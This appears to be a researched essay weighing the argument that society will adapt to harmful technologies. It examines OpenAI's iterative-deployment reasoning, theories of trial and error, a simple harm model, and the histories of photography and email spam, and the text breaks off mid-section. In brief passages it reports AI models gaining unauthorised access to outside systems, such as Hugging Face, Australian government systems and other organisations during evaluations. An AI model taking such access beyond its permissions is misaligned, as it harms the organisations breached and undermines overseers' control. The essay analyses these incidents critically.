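# When does the argument that society will adapt justify releasing a harmful capability?

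## The argument and the premises it needs

The adaptation argument is that releasing a harmful capability is acceptable because society will adjust to it and the harm will shrink. A capability is something a technology lets people do that they could not do before, or could not do cheaply, such as altering a photograph convincingly, sending a million emails or finding the flaw in a bank's software. Adaptation means the changes in habits, technology, institutions or law that reduce the harm once the capability is available. For example, people grow warier of messages from strangers, firms build filters and legislatures pass laws. The main alternative is capability restriction, which stops people from building the capability, or limits who can use it or what it will do.

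OpenAI has set out the argument in a series of public statements since 2023. It draws on similar arguments that writers on risk made about chemicals and drugs, and that policy analysts later made about the internet.

People who use the argument tend to state only the prediction that society will adapt, and leave the listener to conclude that release is therefore permissible. That conclusion can be false even if the prediction is true. In Britain, road collisions involving pedestrians rose and then fell over the last century. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers this history as a typical case of a society adapting to a new technology, and credits speed limits and safety campaigns with part of the fall in deaths. But the fall does not show whether the deaths along the way were acceptable, or whether earlier speed limits would have prevented many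 of them.

### Five premises

To get from the prediction to the justification, a developer needs all of the following:

1. Defences against the harm will form.
2. They will form fast enough.
3. The harm in the meantime is bearable and repairable.
4. Release brings adaptation about better than warnings, restricted access or delay would.
5. The people who bear the cost receive acceptable treatment.

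The first two premises are forecasts, and history provides direct evidence about them. The third is partly a forecast and partly a judgement about what counts as repair, since a bank can refund stolen money but no one can undo a death. The fourth is a comparison, which speakers most often skip. Even if a society adapts completely, the release might still have been a mistake if a public warning would have produced the same defences with fewer victims. The fifth is a moral premise. A fall in total harm does not establish it, because the people who gain from a capability may not be the ones who suffer from it, which is why compensation and consent matter.

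If one premise fails, the adaptation argument fails, though the release may still be justified on other grounds. A developer could argue that the benefits are large enough to justify release even if nobody adapted, but that argument needs different evidence. OpenAI's statements contain both arguments.

### How OpenAI has put it

The earliest of these statements, *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines there as AI systems generally smarter than humans. The company said it would deploy successively more powerful systems and learn from each. It argued that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. OpenAI wanted people to work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low", and to avoid situations in which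 the world has only one chance to get things right. It added that most expert predictions in the field had been wrong, which made planning without experience very difficult.

Releasing successive models to the public so that the company and society learn from their use is called iterative deployment. The 2023 statement does not fully support premise 4. OpenAI compared a gradual arrival of powerful AI with a sudden one, and gradual arrival may well be better. But a developer can also make the arrival gradual by publishing warnings and giving access to a few users first, and the comparison does not show that public release is better than these alternatives.

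OpenAI's 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment* gives more of the reasoning. The company had once pictured AGI as a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. On that view, it is right to treat today's systems with more caution than they seem to deserve, as practice for the jump. OpenAI now saw AGI as one point in a continuous series of systems. If each system resembles the last, the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, and so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The argument depends entirely on that resemblance, which is its weak point, and OpenAI cautions in the same post that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive for future ones.

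In both documents, OpenAI also accepts that relying on society to adapt may not always be enough. In 2023 it wrote that the balance of benefit and harm could shift, and that it would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. In 2025 it listed capability restrictions it might use if a model's risks became unacceptable: deploy only into constrained environments, limit access to trusted users, or release tools that the AI had developed but not the AI itself.

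In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive described an expansion of iterative deployment in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). Under this programme of resilience, companies, governments and society would work together on the new risks. He wrote, "We do not mean this as our only safety strategy". He said OpenAI would also have to make the systems themselves safe, and he could imagine periods in which it gave up some of its users' empowerment for more resilience. He traced the whole strategy to a worry, which he now calls misplaced, about releasing GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

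Zaremba later announced in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the company's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, was finalising more than $130 million in grants for the programme, and he explained their purpose with the examples of fire and electricity. Fire warmed people but also burned down their cities, until societies developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire departments and building codes. After Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station lit part of Manhattan in 1882, electricity killed workers and bystanders, and some cities debated abandoning it. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing laboratories and a national electrical code followed.

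These examples support premise 1 well but help much less with premise 2, as Zaremba half concedes. Fire resilience took millennia and electrical resilience took decades, but society has only years to adapt to AI. "No general purpose technology ever made itself safe", he writes, and in both his histories adaptation came from other people's work, after deaths. A reader could take the electrical code as a reason to release dangerous things and wait for codes, or equally as a reason to write the code first. Zaremba leans towards the second reading when he says that protective systems must grow alongside AI.

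Altman gave the bluntest version in October 2026, when a Politico podcast interviewer asked how his views differed from those of Dario Amodei, who runs the rival developer Anthropic. He said the world should accept some bad things for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's agency (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). He would refuse a guarantee of no major hacks, misuse or scams in exchange for severely restricted access, because he thinks people will do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad. He tied this to adaptation by saying that a lighter regulatory approach means accepting a certain amount of harm "as society figures out the resilience" (Sunil, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’*). He had made a similar point a year earlier, when he said he expected "some really bad stuff" to happen because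 of AI (Çıtak, 2025, *Sam Altman*).

He combines two arguments in the interview. The remark about orders of magnitude is the argument from benefits, which would hold even if no defences ever developed. The remark about resilience is the adaptation argument proper, which treats the harm as temporary. Few people propose the trade he rejects. Releases can be restricted to different degrees, several of which were on OpenAI's own list in 2025. Amodei, as Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it, proposes a regulator modelled on the US aviation authority, with power to require tests and audits and to block or reverse releases that fall short. Such a regulator would not need to promise that there would be no scams.

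Altman told Politico that the world should accept "bounded risks", meaning risks that developers understand, but refuse the really catastrophic ones. According to Sunil, he included among the catastrophic risks a serious loss of control to AI, in which AI systems act against people's intentions in ways that nobody can stop or reverse. In another interview, he called a one-in-ten chance of AI killing people this decade unacceptable.

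Limiting the argument to bounded harms weakens it somewhat. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment began from the premise that experts predict badly, so it is better to release a system and learn from the results. But sorting capabilities into bounded and catastrophic before release requires someone to predict the worst outcome, which is the hardest part to get right. Altman's interview came after a summer in which OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into Australian government systems.

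People also disagree about who should do the sorting. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, objected that "a handful of tech oligarchs" should not make that decision for everyone else. The AI critic Gary Marcus complained that the public was expected to put up with the harm while the developers grew rich. Both complaints concern premise 5 and could hold even if society does adapt.

### The general case for trial and error

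The best arguments for relying on adaptation come from people with no commercial stake in releasing a model. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the classic one in *Searching for Safety*. He argued that resilience, by which he meant learning from error and recovering in better shape, usually protects people better than preventing harm in advance. Trial and error accepts small dangers to avoid or lessen large ones. The opposite rule, trial without error, forbids anyone to introduce a technology before solving the problems it will create. But people discover most of those problems by using the technology, so the rule blocks the main way of learning what they need to know to follow it.

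Prevention can also do harm. In one of his examples, as summarised by the reference site Contemporary Thinkers, a ban on a long-used chemical of very low toxicity may drive people to a substitute they know much less about. Rules that impose the practice now accepted as safest block the experiments that would find a safer one. Similarly, Bernardi and colleagues observe that removing an AI model's knowledge of virology might hinder a would-be bioterrorist, but might equally hinder students and the scientists who fight disease. A fair comparison of release and restriction has to count the people a restriction harms, even though they are hard to identify because they are the people some discovery never reached.

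Wildavsky made an exception for large-scale harm, which he agreed society should sometimes try to prevent. In an earlier essay, *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagine surroundings so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and end in catastrophe. They write that people there would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Premise 3 is therefore part of the theory. Trial and error works when the errors are small, somebody notices them, and the experimenter can stop. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, does not meet the last condition because its developer cannot recall it once the error is discovered.

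In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), the policy analyst Adam Thierer added an argument about the people who raise alarms. He defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology, especially one that young people use. Such panics take the form of an appeal to fear. One example is the argument that violent video games will make children violent, that violence will follow if we let children play them, and that we should therefore forbid them. Thierer objects to each step, arguing that the evidence for the causal claim is disputed, that a violent child's family and history may explain more than the game does, that children react differently, and that parents have milder remedies than prohibition. Where a fear turns out to be valid, he thinks learning, experiment and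 coping serve people better than precautionary rules, and that education should come first. His book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) has a chapter called "Taking Adaptation Seriously". He later applied the idea of technopanics to AI in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024), which called 2023 and 2024 banner years for AI technopanics.

His history is a useful check on anyone who forecasts disaster, but a false alarm is weak evidence that society adapts. If comic books never corrupted the young, society had nothing to adapt to, and we can learn little from the episode about how quickly defences form when a harm is real. Advocates of release often fail to separate cases like this, where the harm was small from the start, from cases where people reduced a large harm.

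The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest recent case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and argue that new methods may arrive quickly but have their effects only after people build products, adopt them, and change how organisations work. Factories didn't show the gains from electricity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners had to redesign the whole building around the production line. By August 2024 about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI also takes decades to spread, society will have that long to adjust.

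Those usage figures are more than two years old. A more basic problem with using the essay's speed limits to support premise 2 is that they apply to institutions that behave carefully. A hospital has to validate a diagnostic tool and retrain its staff before the tool does any good, but a fraudster can use a voice-cloning program without satisfying a regulator or retraining anyone. Benefits may therefore spread slowly while some harms spread fast, in which case slow diffusion makes the balance worse for a time. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that both benefits and risks come mainly from deploying AI, and much less from developing it. Events in 2026 fit that claim poorly. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, not during use by customers.

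The policy advice in "AI as Normal Technology" holds up better than its timetable. The paper borrows a definition of resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm, and stresses that resilience means acting before the harm occurs. It sorts the measures into four groups. The first protects democratic institutions in general, such as a free press. The second builds technical knowledge and expertise in government. The third consists of direct defences that help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. The paper predicts that people of very different views will support these three groups. The fourth, which includes open model releases and competition among developers, would help if AI is normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. The paper cautiously favours this group and recommends that governments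 stay ready to change course.

They argue against the opposite policy, which they call nonproliferation, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, costs keep falling, and enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. Relying on a few guarded models also leaves everyone exposed when one of them leaks. This is a strong argument that restriction alone is a brittle plan, but a weaker argument that any particular release is harmless, since a restriction that fails in two years still gives society two years to adapt. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability an adaptation buffer.

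### Where adaptation acts

The claim that "society will adapt" doesn't specify who does what. Bernardi and colleagues make it precise with a causal chain of five steps: somebody develops a capability, it diffuses to users, a user does something dangerous with it, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Intervening before development or diffusion modifies the capability, in their terms, and amounts to capability restriction. Adaptation means intervening at the later steps to reduce the damage without changing the capability or how far it spreads.

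Adaptive measures come in three kinds, according to the step they block. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more costly. Defence stops a use that does occur from succeeding. Remedy limits the consequences of a use that succeeds.

Their example is spear phishing, which uses deceptive messages tailored to a particular person. Suppose a criminal uses a language model to write such messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer, gets into its systems, and sells what he finds to a foreign state that copies a weapon. For avoidance, the company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to obtain, and the government can credibly threaten punishment. For defence, the company can train its staff, install software that flags suspicious messages, and confine the most sensitive files to a few people who need a colleague's approval to open them. For remedy, the company can keep false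 documents on its servers to mislead the buyer, and the government can make working for the foreign state less attractive to employees with unwritten know-how.

Someone has to carry out and pay for every measure on that list, and most of the people responsible had no part in building the language model. Even a remedy may require preparation before anyone has suffered harm. Decoy documents, for example, are useless unless somebody planted them before the break-in.

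Bernardi and colleagues urge adaptation as a complement to restriction, which they argue weakens with time. Training GPT-3, a 2020 model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Users can strip safeguards from open models cheaply, and thieves can steal closed ones. Still, Bernardi and colleagues do not recommend early release. One of their nine recommendations is staged release, which makes a system available in steps so that society has more time to adapt.

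They also acknowledge that adaptation can fail. Adapting takes a repeated cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring whether it worked, and they define resilience as the capacity to keep that cycle going. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. AI may create problems faster than institutions can work through the cycle, and some damage may be permanent.

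### A simple model of the harm

A little arithmetic makes the premises easier to compare. Let the harm in month t after release be

h(t) = r + (h0 − r)e^(−t/τ)

Here h0 is the harm per month at release, r is the residual harm, the monthly level that continues after adaptation has levelled off, and τ (tau) is the speed of adjustment in months. After τ months, the gap between the current harm and the residual has shrunk to about 37% of its original size. A small τ means quick adaptation. Adding up the months from release to month T gives

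H(T) = rT + (h0 − r)τ(1 − e^(−T/τ))

Take ten years, so that T is 120, and set the initial harm at 100 in whatever unit suits the case.

| Scenario | h0 | r | τ (months) | Total harm over 120 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 100 | 20 | 24 | about 4,307 |
| Faster adjustment | 100 | 20 | 6 | about 2,880 |
| Higher residual harm | 100 | 50 | 24 | about 7,192 |
| Lower initial harm | 50 | 20 | 24 | about 3,115 |

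In the base case, residual harm over ten years accounts for 2,400 of the 4,307 units, and the other 1,907 are the extra harm while people adjust. Adapting four times as fast reduces the total by about 1,427 units, while letting the residual settle at 50 instead of 20 adds about 2,885. Monthly harm halves even in that worse scenario, so after ten years an observer could truthfully say in either case that society had adapted.

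The speed of adaptation matters most for the transition cost, which is the harm people suffer between release and the point where adaptation levels off. The curve never quite reaches r, but less than 1% of the gap remains after 5τ, which we can take as the levelling-off point. When τ is 24 months, adaptation takes the full ten years to level off, and the transition cost is the whole 4,307. When τ is 6 months, it takes thirty months, and the transition cost is about 1,077.

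The same calculation applies to premise 4. Suppose the developer waits a year, nobody prepares, and the total still covers the same ten years. The total falls only from 4,307 to about 4,059, because the same curve begins twelve months later. If people use that year to halve the initial harm, the total drops to about 2,872, roughly what the fourfold faster adjustment achieved. Most of that reduction comes from the preparation rather than the delay itself. These totals omit the benefits that users forgo while they wait, which a full comparison would have to subtract from the harm avoided.

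The model also makes the adaptation argument look stronger than it is in several ways. It starts harm at its peak, but real harm may climb for years as misusers learn, the way pedestrian collisions did. It treats harm as a smooth monthly flow, which leaves out single catastrophic events. If one misuse in the third month kills a great many people, the value of τ hardly matters. The model also holds capability fixed. Suppose instead that a new release every twelve months pushes harm back up to 100. With the base-case values, monthly harm never falls below about 69, and the ten-year total is about 9,955, more than double the base case, even though people adapt to each release as fast as before.

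The sum also leaves out how the harm is distributed among victims. The same total of a hundred units could be a small nuisance to a million people or the ruin of a few.

### Five questions for every case

The history of a capability can supply rough values for these quantities, along with the things that the formula omits. Each of the eight cases, from the photograph to the engineered pathogen, therefore has to answer the same questions:

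1. What adjusted: habits, technology, institutions or law?
2. What caused the adjustment? If the cause was a warning, a statute or a campaign by victims, the case gives little support to the claim that release does the work.
3. How long did it take, counting from the time the capability became available?
4. What harm remained once adaptation had levelled off?
5. Who paid in the meantime, and did anyone ask them or make it good?

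## Photography, from the Kodak camera to Photoshop

Photography caused two kinds of harm that people often treat as one. Strangers could take someone's picture, and companies could print it on advertisements, without asking. Altered pictures could also deceive viewers. The two harms need separate histories because different people built the defences against each, and one set of defences works much better than the other.

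### Pictures without consent

George Eastman put the Kodak on sale in 1888. Most earlier cameras stood on a tripod and took glass plates, so people generally knew when somebody was photographing them. The Kodak was a handheld box with film for a hundred pictures. When the film ran out, the owner posted the camera to the factory, where staff developed the pictures and reloaded it. Taking a photograph now required little skill, and newspapers soon complained of "Kodak fiends" who snapped bathers and courting couples. Some resorts banned cameras on the beach.

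Two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, turned this sort of complaint into a legal theory in "The Right to Privacy", published in December 1890. English judges had long stopped people from publishing others' private letters and drawings, usually on the grounds that they were property. Warren and Brandeis argued that the judges were really protecting the person. If so, courts could protect a person's image on the same principle, without a new statute.

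New York's highest court tested the theory in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co.* (1902). According to Alton Parker's opinion, Abigail Roberson, who was still a minor, alleged that a box manufacturer and a flour company, Franklin Mills, had obtained her likeness without her knowledge and printed about 25,000 copies under the words "Flour of the Family". The posters went up in shops, warehouses and saloons, and people who recognised her jeered. She said she suffered a severe nervous shock, took to her bed and had to call a physician. She sued for $15,000 and an order to stop the printing.

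The lower court agreed that she had a case, but the Court of Appeals ruled against her by four votes to three. Parker, the chief judge, said she could not claim libel, since the picture was a good likeness and nobody had shown that an advertisement for flour exposed her to ridicule. He added that others would have taken the choice of their picture as a compliment to their beauty. Her remaining claim was a right to privacy, but he found no mention of one in the great legal commentators, or anywhere before 1890. He read the English cases as being about property after all. In one, a workman had made extra copies of etchings by Queen Victoria and Prince Albert, and the judge who stopped their exhibition relied on the prince's ownership and the workman's breach of trust.

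His other reason was a fear that if Roberson could stop the flour company, anyone could stop a newspaper from printing a portrait that "an impertinent individual with a camera" had taken in the street. The same right would then have to cover written descriptions, gossip and insults. A legislature, by contrast, could forbid people to use someone's picture for advertising without consent and leave the rest of the law unchanged.

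The decision caused an outcry. Rosenthal and Werbin, in a retrospective on New York's privacy law, quote the *New York Times* of August 1902 on the "savage and horrible practice" that the court had allowed. In 1903 the state legislature did much as the judge had suggested and made it a crime to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. The law also let victims sue for damages and an injunction. It came too late for Roberson, whose face had been on saloon walls before the court heard her case. In 1904 the judge, by then running for president, complained that photographers would not leave him alone. Roberson replied in an open letter that, under his own ruling, he had no right to stop them.

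Georgia's supreme court went further in 1905 and recognised a right to privacy without any statute, as Warren and Brandeis had proposed and New York's judges had refused to do. An insurance company had printed a photograph of Paolo Pavesich, an Atlanta artist, beside one of a shabby and sickly man, with a caption in which Pavesich praised a policy he had never bought. Other states followed Georgia over several decades.

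None of these lawmakers restricted the camera itself. Anyone could still photograph a stranger in the street, keep the picture, show it to friends and usually publish it as news. New York banned one profitable use, in advertising. The bather who objected to a snapshot in 1889 never got a remedy, but manners changed as people grew used to cameras and bought their own. That may not count as adaptation, because nobody had built a defence and it is hard to tell how much the harm shrank and how much people gave up complaining. The case for adaptation is clearer in advertising, where a company that used someone's face without permission now risked prosecution and damages. New York's statutory right still exists, according to the legal publisher Meyerowitz Communications.

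The statute came fifteen years after the first Kodak. Warren and Brandeis's warning had been in print for almost twelve years without moving the legislature when Roberson lost her case, and the legislature acted within a year of her defeat. This suggests that legislators respond more readily to victims than to articles, and an advocate of early release could take some comfort from that. But legislators did not need a victim to work out the rule. They could have passed the same short law in 1890 without restricting amateur photographers. Roberson's injury didn't require a Kodak, only a portrait and a cheap way to print it 25,000 times.

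The statute also left much harm unaddressed. For example, it did not cover a man who passed around a private photograph of a former lover, because he was not using it for advertising. Most American states had no law against sharing such photographs until the 2010s.

### Altered pictures

Photographers altered their work from the beginning. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, draws on the historians Mia Fineman and Andie Tucher to show how ordinary this was. Early negatives could not capture land and sky in one exposure, so photographers combined two, often reusing the same clouds. Portrait studios employed artists to beautify sitters. Retouching was common enough in the nineteenth century that photographic societies in London and Paris tried to keep retouched prints out of their exhibitions.

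The first major public argument about faked photographs came in New York in 1869, when the police arrested a photographer named William Mumler. He sold portraits in which a faint figure, supposedly a dead relative or friend, appeared behind the sitter. At his hearing, other photographers described several ways to produce such a ghost. The showman P. T. Barnum testified against him and brought a picture that a photographer had made to order, showing Barnum with the ghost of Abraham Lincoln. Mumler's customers swore that they recognised their dead. Everyone at the hearing had learned that spirit photographs could be faked, but the prosecution could not prove that Mumler's were. The judge said that he suspected a trick, but he let Mumler go for lack of proof.

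The next day, the *New York World* asked who could trust a photograph from now on. Habgood-Coote observes that the column reads much like recent predictions about AI-generated video, including the fears it expressed for private reputations and for future historians.

The newspaper was right that worse fakes would come. After the Paris Commune, the city's revolutionary government, fell in 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert staged its atrocities with actors and pasted the revolutionaries' heads onto the actors' bodies. He sold the pictures widely, labelled with dates and names. As late as the 1930s, a historian took them for unaltered photographs of staged events. American newspapers routinely touched up pictures by hand, and in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote, "Everybody fakes". In the 1920s the *New York Evening Graphic* illustrated scandals with composites, many of them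 sexualised pictures of women. Nobody compensated these women, the defeated revolutionaries or the mourners who had paid Mumler for ghost photographs.

News photographers eventually changed their conduct, as reporters had before them. In the 1880s reporters openly added invented colour to their stories, and "fake" was a neutral word for the technique. By the late 1890s they wanted to be known as professionals who reported facts, and the word had become an insult. Press photographers later adopted the same commitment to facts and used "fake" as an insult too. Habgood-Coote dates the decline of manipulation to the years after the 1930s, so the adjustment took about half a century, counting from the 1880s, when newspapers became able to print photographs directly. It also depended on who ran the press. In the same decades Stalin's retouchers were removing disgraced comrades from official photographs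 with scalpel and airbrush.

Courts found a defence sooner, because they had always had to deal with evidence that might be false. In the later nineteenth century, American judges came to treat a photograph much like a map or a sketch, as an illustration of a witness's testimony. Somebody who knew the scene had to swear that the picture showed it fairly, and the other side could cross-examine that witness. For pictures that no witness could vouch for, such as those from an unattended security camera, courts later accepted proof that the equipment worked reliably. The American federal rules of 1975 still do not require the photographer to testify, so a witness can vouch in good faith for a picture that somebody else has altered.

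### What people learned from Photoshop

Adobe began selling Photoshop in 1990, which let amateurs do at home work that had taken skilled retouchers hours. Altman compared AI to Photoshop at a US Senate hearing in 2023. According to Gizmodo's *Altman Says AI's Effect on Society Could Be Like Photoshop 'On Steroids'*, he said that photoshopped images fooled people for a while, but that people "pretty quickly developed an understanding that images might be photoshopped". He expected the same to happen with AI, but to a greater degree.

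Taken literally, the claim is hard to dispute, but people already knew before Photoshop that photographs could deceive. Readers of the *World* knew it in 1869. In 1985, five years before Photoshop was released, the *Whole Earth Review* put a faked flying saucer on its cover and announced the end of photography as evidence of anything. But knowing that fakes exist protects people only if they can tell which pictures are fake or have some other way of deciding what to believe.

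In *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (2017), the psychologists Nightingale, Wade and Watson ran two online experiments. Volunteers each looked at ten photographs, half of them digitally altered, for as long as they liked and said whether each one had been altered. Nightingale had airbrushed faces, added or removed objects, distorted the geometry of buildings and trees, made shadows inconsistent, or done all four at once. In one picture she removed two links from the tower of a suspension bridge, and in another she flipped a man's face so that the light fell on the wrong side. Volunteers also had to click on the part they thought was false. In the first experiment they did this only if they suspected a change, and in the second they did it for every picture.

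| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 707 | 659 |
| All photographs classified correctly (guessing gives 50%) | 66% | 62% |
| Originals recognised as original | 72% | 58% |
| Altered photographs recognised as altered | 60% | 65% |
| Alterations located correctly | 45% | 56% |
| Locations correct by guessing | 24% | 17% |

The second experiment was partly a check on the first, which had used pictures from the internet, where someone might already have edited the supposed originals. For the second, Nightingale took new photographs herself. People again did better than chance, but not by much.

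Viewers with these rates would do badly in ordinary life, where probably fewer than half of pictures are altered. If one photograph in ten were altered and people performed as they did in the first experiment, they would catch 60 of the 100 altered photographs in every thousand. They would also wrongly suspect 252 of the 900 originals, so fewer than one in five of the photographs they suspected would be altered.

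General wariness helped only a little. In the first experiment, volunteers who believed that more than 70% of the photographs around them were manipulated had about 22% higher odds of catching an altered picture than the rest, and they did not raise more false alarms. Nightingale and colleagues thought this surprising enough to need replication. In their second experiment the advantage was 18%, and there was weaker evidence that these volunteers were better at telling altered pictures from unaltered ones. People also did not reliably notice physical impossibilities, such as a shadow pointing the wrong way. The best predictor of detection in the second experiment was how much the editor had changed the colour and brightness of the pixels, with a correlation of 0.80. A forger who changes a small but important detail therefore has a good chance of going undetected.

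The volunteers had some advantages over ordinary viewers. They knew to expect fakes and typically spent 24 to 30 seconds on a picture, far longer than most people give a photograph on their phone. Their average age was about 26, so most of them had grown up with Photoshop. But the test also removed the caption, the publisher and every other clue that people normally use to judge a picture. The results show that 27 years of Photoshop had not taught people to see alterations, though not how often people believe false pictures in daily life, where they can ask who published them.

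### Why photographs kept their credibility

If people can't spot a fake, something else must explain why photographs are still useful as evidence. Habgood-Coote thinks the explanation has always been the people behind the photograph rather than the image itself. Someone reading a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it, most of whom she could not name. He argues that trust in a photograph works the same way, and is reasonable as long as the people who take, edit and publish photographs mostly keep to good rules and punish those who don't. On this view, a new tool for faking makes photographs less reliable to a degree that depends on how many people break the rules. It does not suddenly make them worthless, since people were already breaking the rules.

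The rules do have some force. In 2015 the World Press Photo contest disqualified 22 entrants for manipulation, including an overall prize winner, and then issued a new code of ethics. But compliance is less consistent than his account might suggest. In a survey of photojournalists from the same year, cited by Nightingale and colleagues, a quarter admitted that they at least sometimes altered the content of their pictures. The rules also bind only people with a professional reputation to lose, so they offer little protection against an anonymous account or a litigant who alters a photo to win a case.

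The philosopher Regina Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, gives a different explanation. Most of what anyone knows about public events comes from other people's accounts, and in her view recordings act as a "backstop" that keeps those people honest. Sometimes recordings correct a lie after the fact. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until a tape emerged on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation. More often, she thinks, recordings deter lies, because people describing a public event know that somebody may have filmed it. This deterrent effect is plausible but unmeasured, and she only suspects that people give less false testimony than they did before recording became common.

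Rini responded to the same argument three years before Altman made it. She gave four reasons why people who adapted to Photoshop might not adapt to fabricated video. Video grips people more than still pictures do. Machine learning lets a forger answer a challenge quickly by producing a second recording to support the first. It also lets forgers flood the public with conflicting fakes until people stop trusting anything. Her last reason is that people have relied on video to check still photographs. In 2019, for example, a picture circulated that seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger at a rally. A journalist who doubted it looked for the video, which showed something only slightly less odd. If people settle doubts about photographs this way, they coped with Photoshop partly because video was still hard to fake. "We're falling down one ledge at a time," Rini told Axios for *Philosophers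 tackle deepfakes* (2019), and she was not sure that people would have anything to fall back on after video.

The dates suggest that Rini and Habgood-Coote are each right about a different period. Press photographers had won their reputation by the middle of the twentieth century, long before ordinary people carried video cameras, so video cannot explain how photographs first became trustworthy. Some early films were faked too, including naval battles that audiences watched during the Spanish-American War of 1898, which were staged with toy boats. For the years since Photoshop, though, Rini better explains how people deal with a doubtful picture from a stranger, where no editor's reputation is at stake. Habgood-Coote replies that sources can check one another without any of them being the foundation for the rest. That may be true, but such checking works less well when all the sources become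 easier to fake at once.

The Photoshop precedent gives limited support to the adaptation argument. Most of the adaptation came from institutions that already existed and had taken decades to develop. The public learned to be suspicious of photographs but not to tell which ones were fake. Suspicion can also lead people to reject genuine photographs. In the second experiment, volunteers who had to search every picture for a change took 42% of the genuine photographs for fakes.

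Rini thinks that people's reliance on recordings has been reasonable, and that accepting only near-infallible evidence would often deprive them of valuable information. She therefore rejects the view that a loss of trust in recordings would be welcome because skilled forgers could always fake them and people should never have relied on them so much. She argues that even someone who disagrees should worry about the transition, because nobody alive has practised living without recordings, and people may become too credulous or too paranoid. Recordings have also helped people whose word others tend to dismiss, such as the Black Americans who filmed police brutality on their phones. If officials can dismiss such films as fakes, these people lose more than those whom the public would have believed anyway.

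## Email spam

Spam is the strongest historical case for the adaptation argument. Nearly half of all email is still spam, but people who use a large email provider see very little of it because providers learned to filter most of it out. Recipients didn't have to become good at spotting spam, and nobody needs a licence to send email.

### From one advertisement to a flood

In a short 1975 memo, the engineer Jon Postel pointed out that a computer on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, had no way to refuse messages from a particular sender. The network kept its open design, and on 3 May 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketing manager at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), used the network to advertise a new computer. Templeton's *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978* describes the message as an attempt to reach every ARPANET address on the American west coast. It went to 393 people, according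 to CJR's *And that's the way it was*, and the network's administrators reprimanded Thuerk, though he made some sales. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 3rd* reports one recipient's complaint that the message had shut down his system.

A reprimand could work on a small network whose administrators knew the users, but not by April 1994, when two Arizona immigration lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their services on more than 5,000 Usenet discussion groups. Readers sent so many complaints that the servers of the couple's internet provider crashed, and the company closed their account. Canter and Siegel said the posting had earned them about $100,000, and they wrote a book telling others how to do the same.

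Imitators came quickly because sending email costs almost nothing. Mailing a thousand paper advertisements cost between $250 and $1,000 in the 2000s, while spammers for hire charged under $80 for a million emails, according to *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008). At that price a sender can profit even if almost everyone ignores the message. By 2008 spammers were sending an estimated 120 billion messages a day.

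### Blocklists and filters

The first widespread defence was the blocklist. From the late 1990s, volunteers and companies published lists of the internet addresses that spam came from, and a mail server could refuse any message from an address on the list. In 2008 Kanich and colleagues watched 40,864 computers that were sending spam and found 81% of them on one such list. Most of these were already listed when the researchers first saw them receive orders to send spam. The rest were typically added within an hour and a half.

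Spammers responded by sending from other people's computers. They infected home and office machines with malware and joined them into networks called botnets, so they always had a fresh address to send from. This shifted some of the harm onto the owners of the infected machines. It also made blocking less precise, because many people can share one internet address. One address on an academic network in North Carolina had 19 infected computers behind it, and blocking it would also have blocked mail from everyone else who used it.

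The next filters examined the message itself. Early ones used hand-written rules, such as "reject anything that mentions Viagra". In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham popularised the Bayesian filter, a statistical method that uses past mail to calculate how strongly each word indicates spam. Suppose a word appears in 40% of spam and 1% of good mail, and half of all mail is spam. Out of 1,000 messages, 200 spam messages and 5 good ones will contain the word, so the probability that a message containing it is spam is 200/205, or about 97.6%.

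Deleting every message with this word would lose one good message in a hundred and still miss 60% of the spam, so the filter combines many words. The first word makes the odds 40 to 1 in favour of spam. If the message also contains a word that is ten times as common in spam as in good mail, the odds rise to 400 to 1, a 99.75% probability of spam. If the second word is instead the name of the recipient's current project, which is forty times as common in her good mail, the odds fall back to even and the message should go through. Multiplying the odds this way assumes that words occur independently, which is false, but the method works well anyway.

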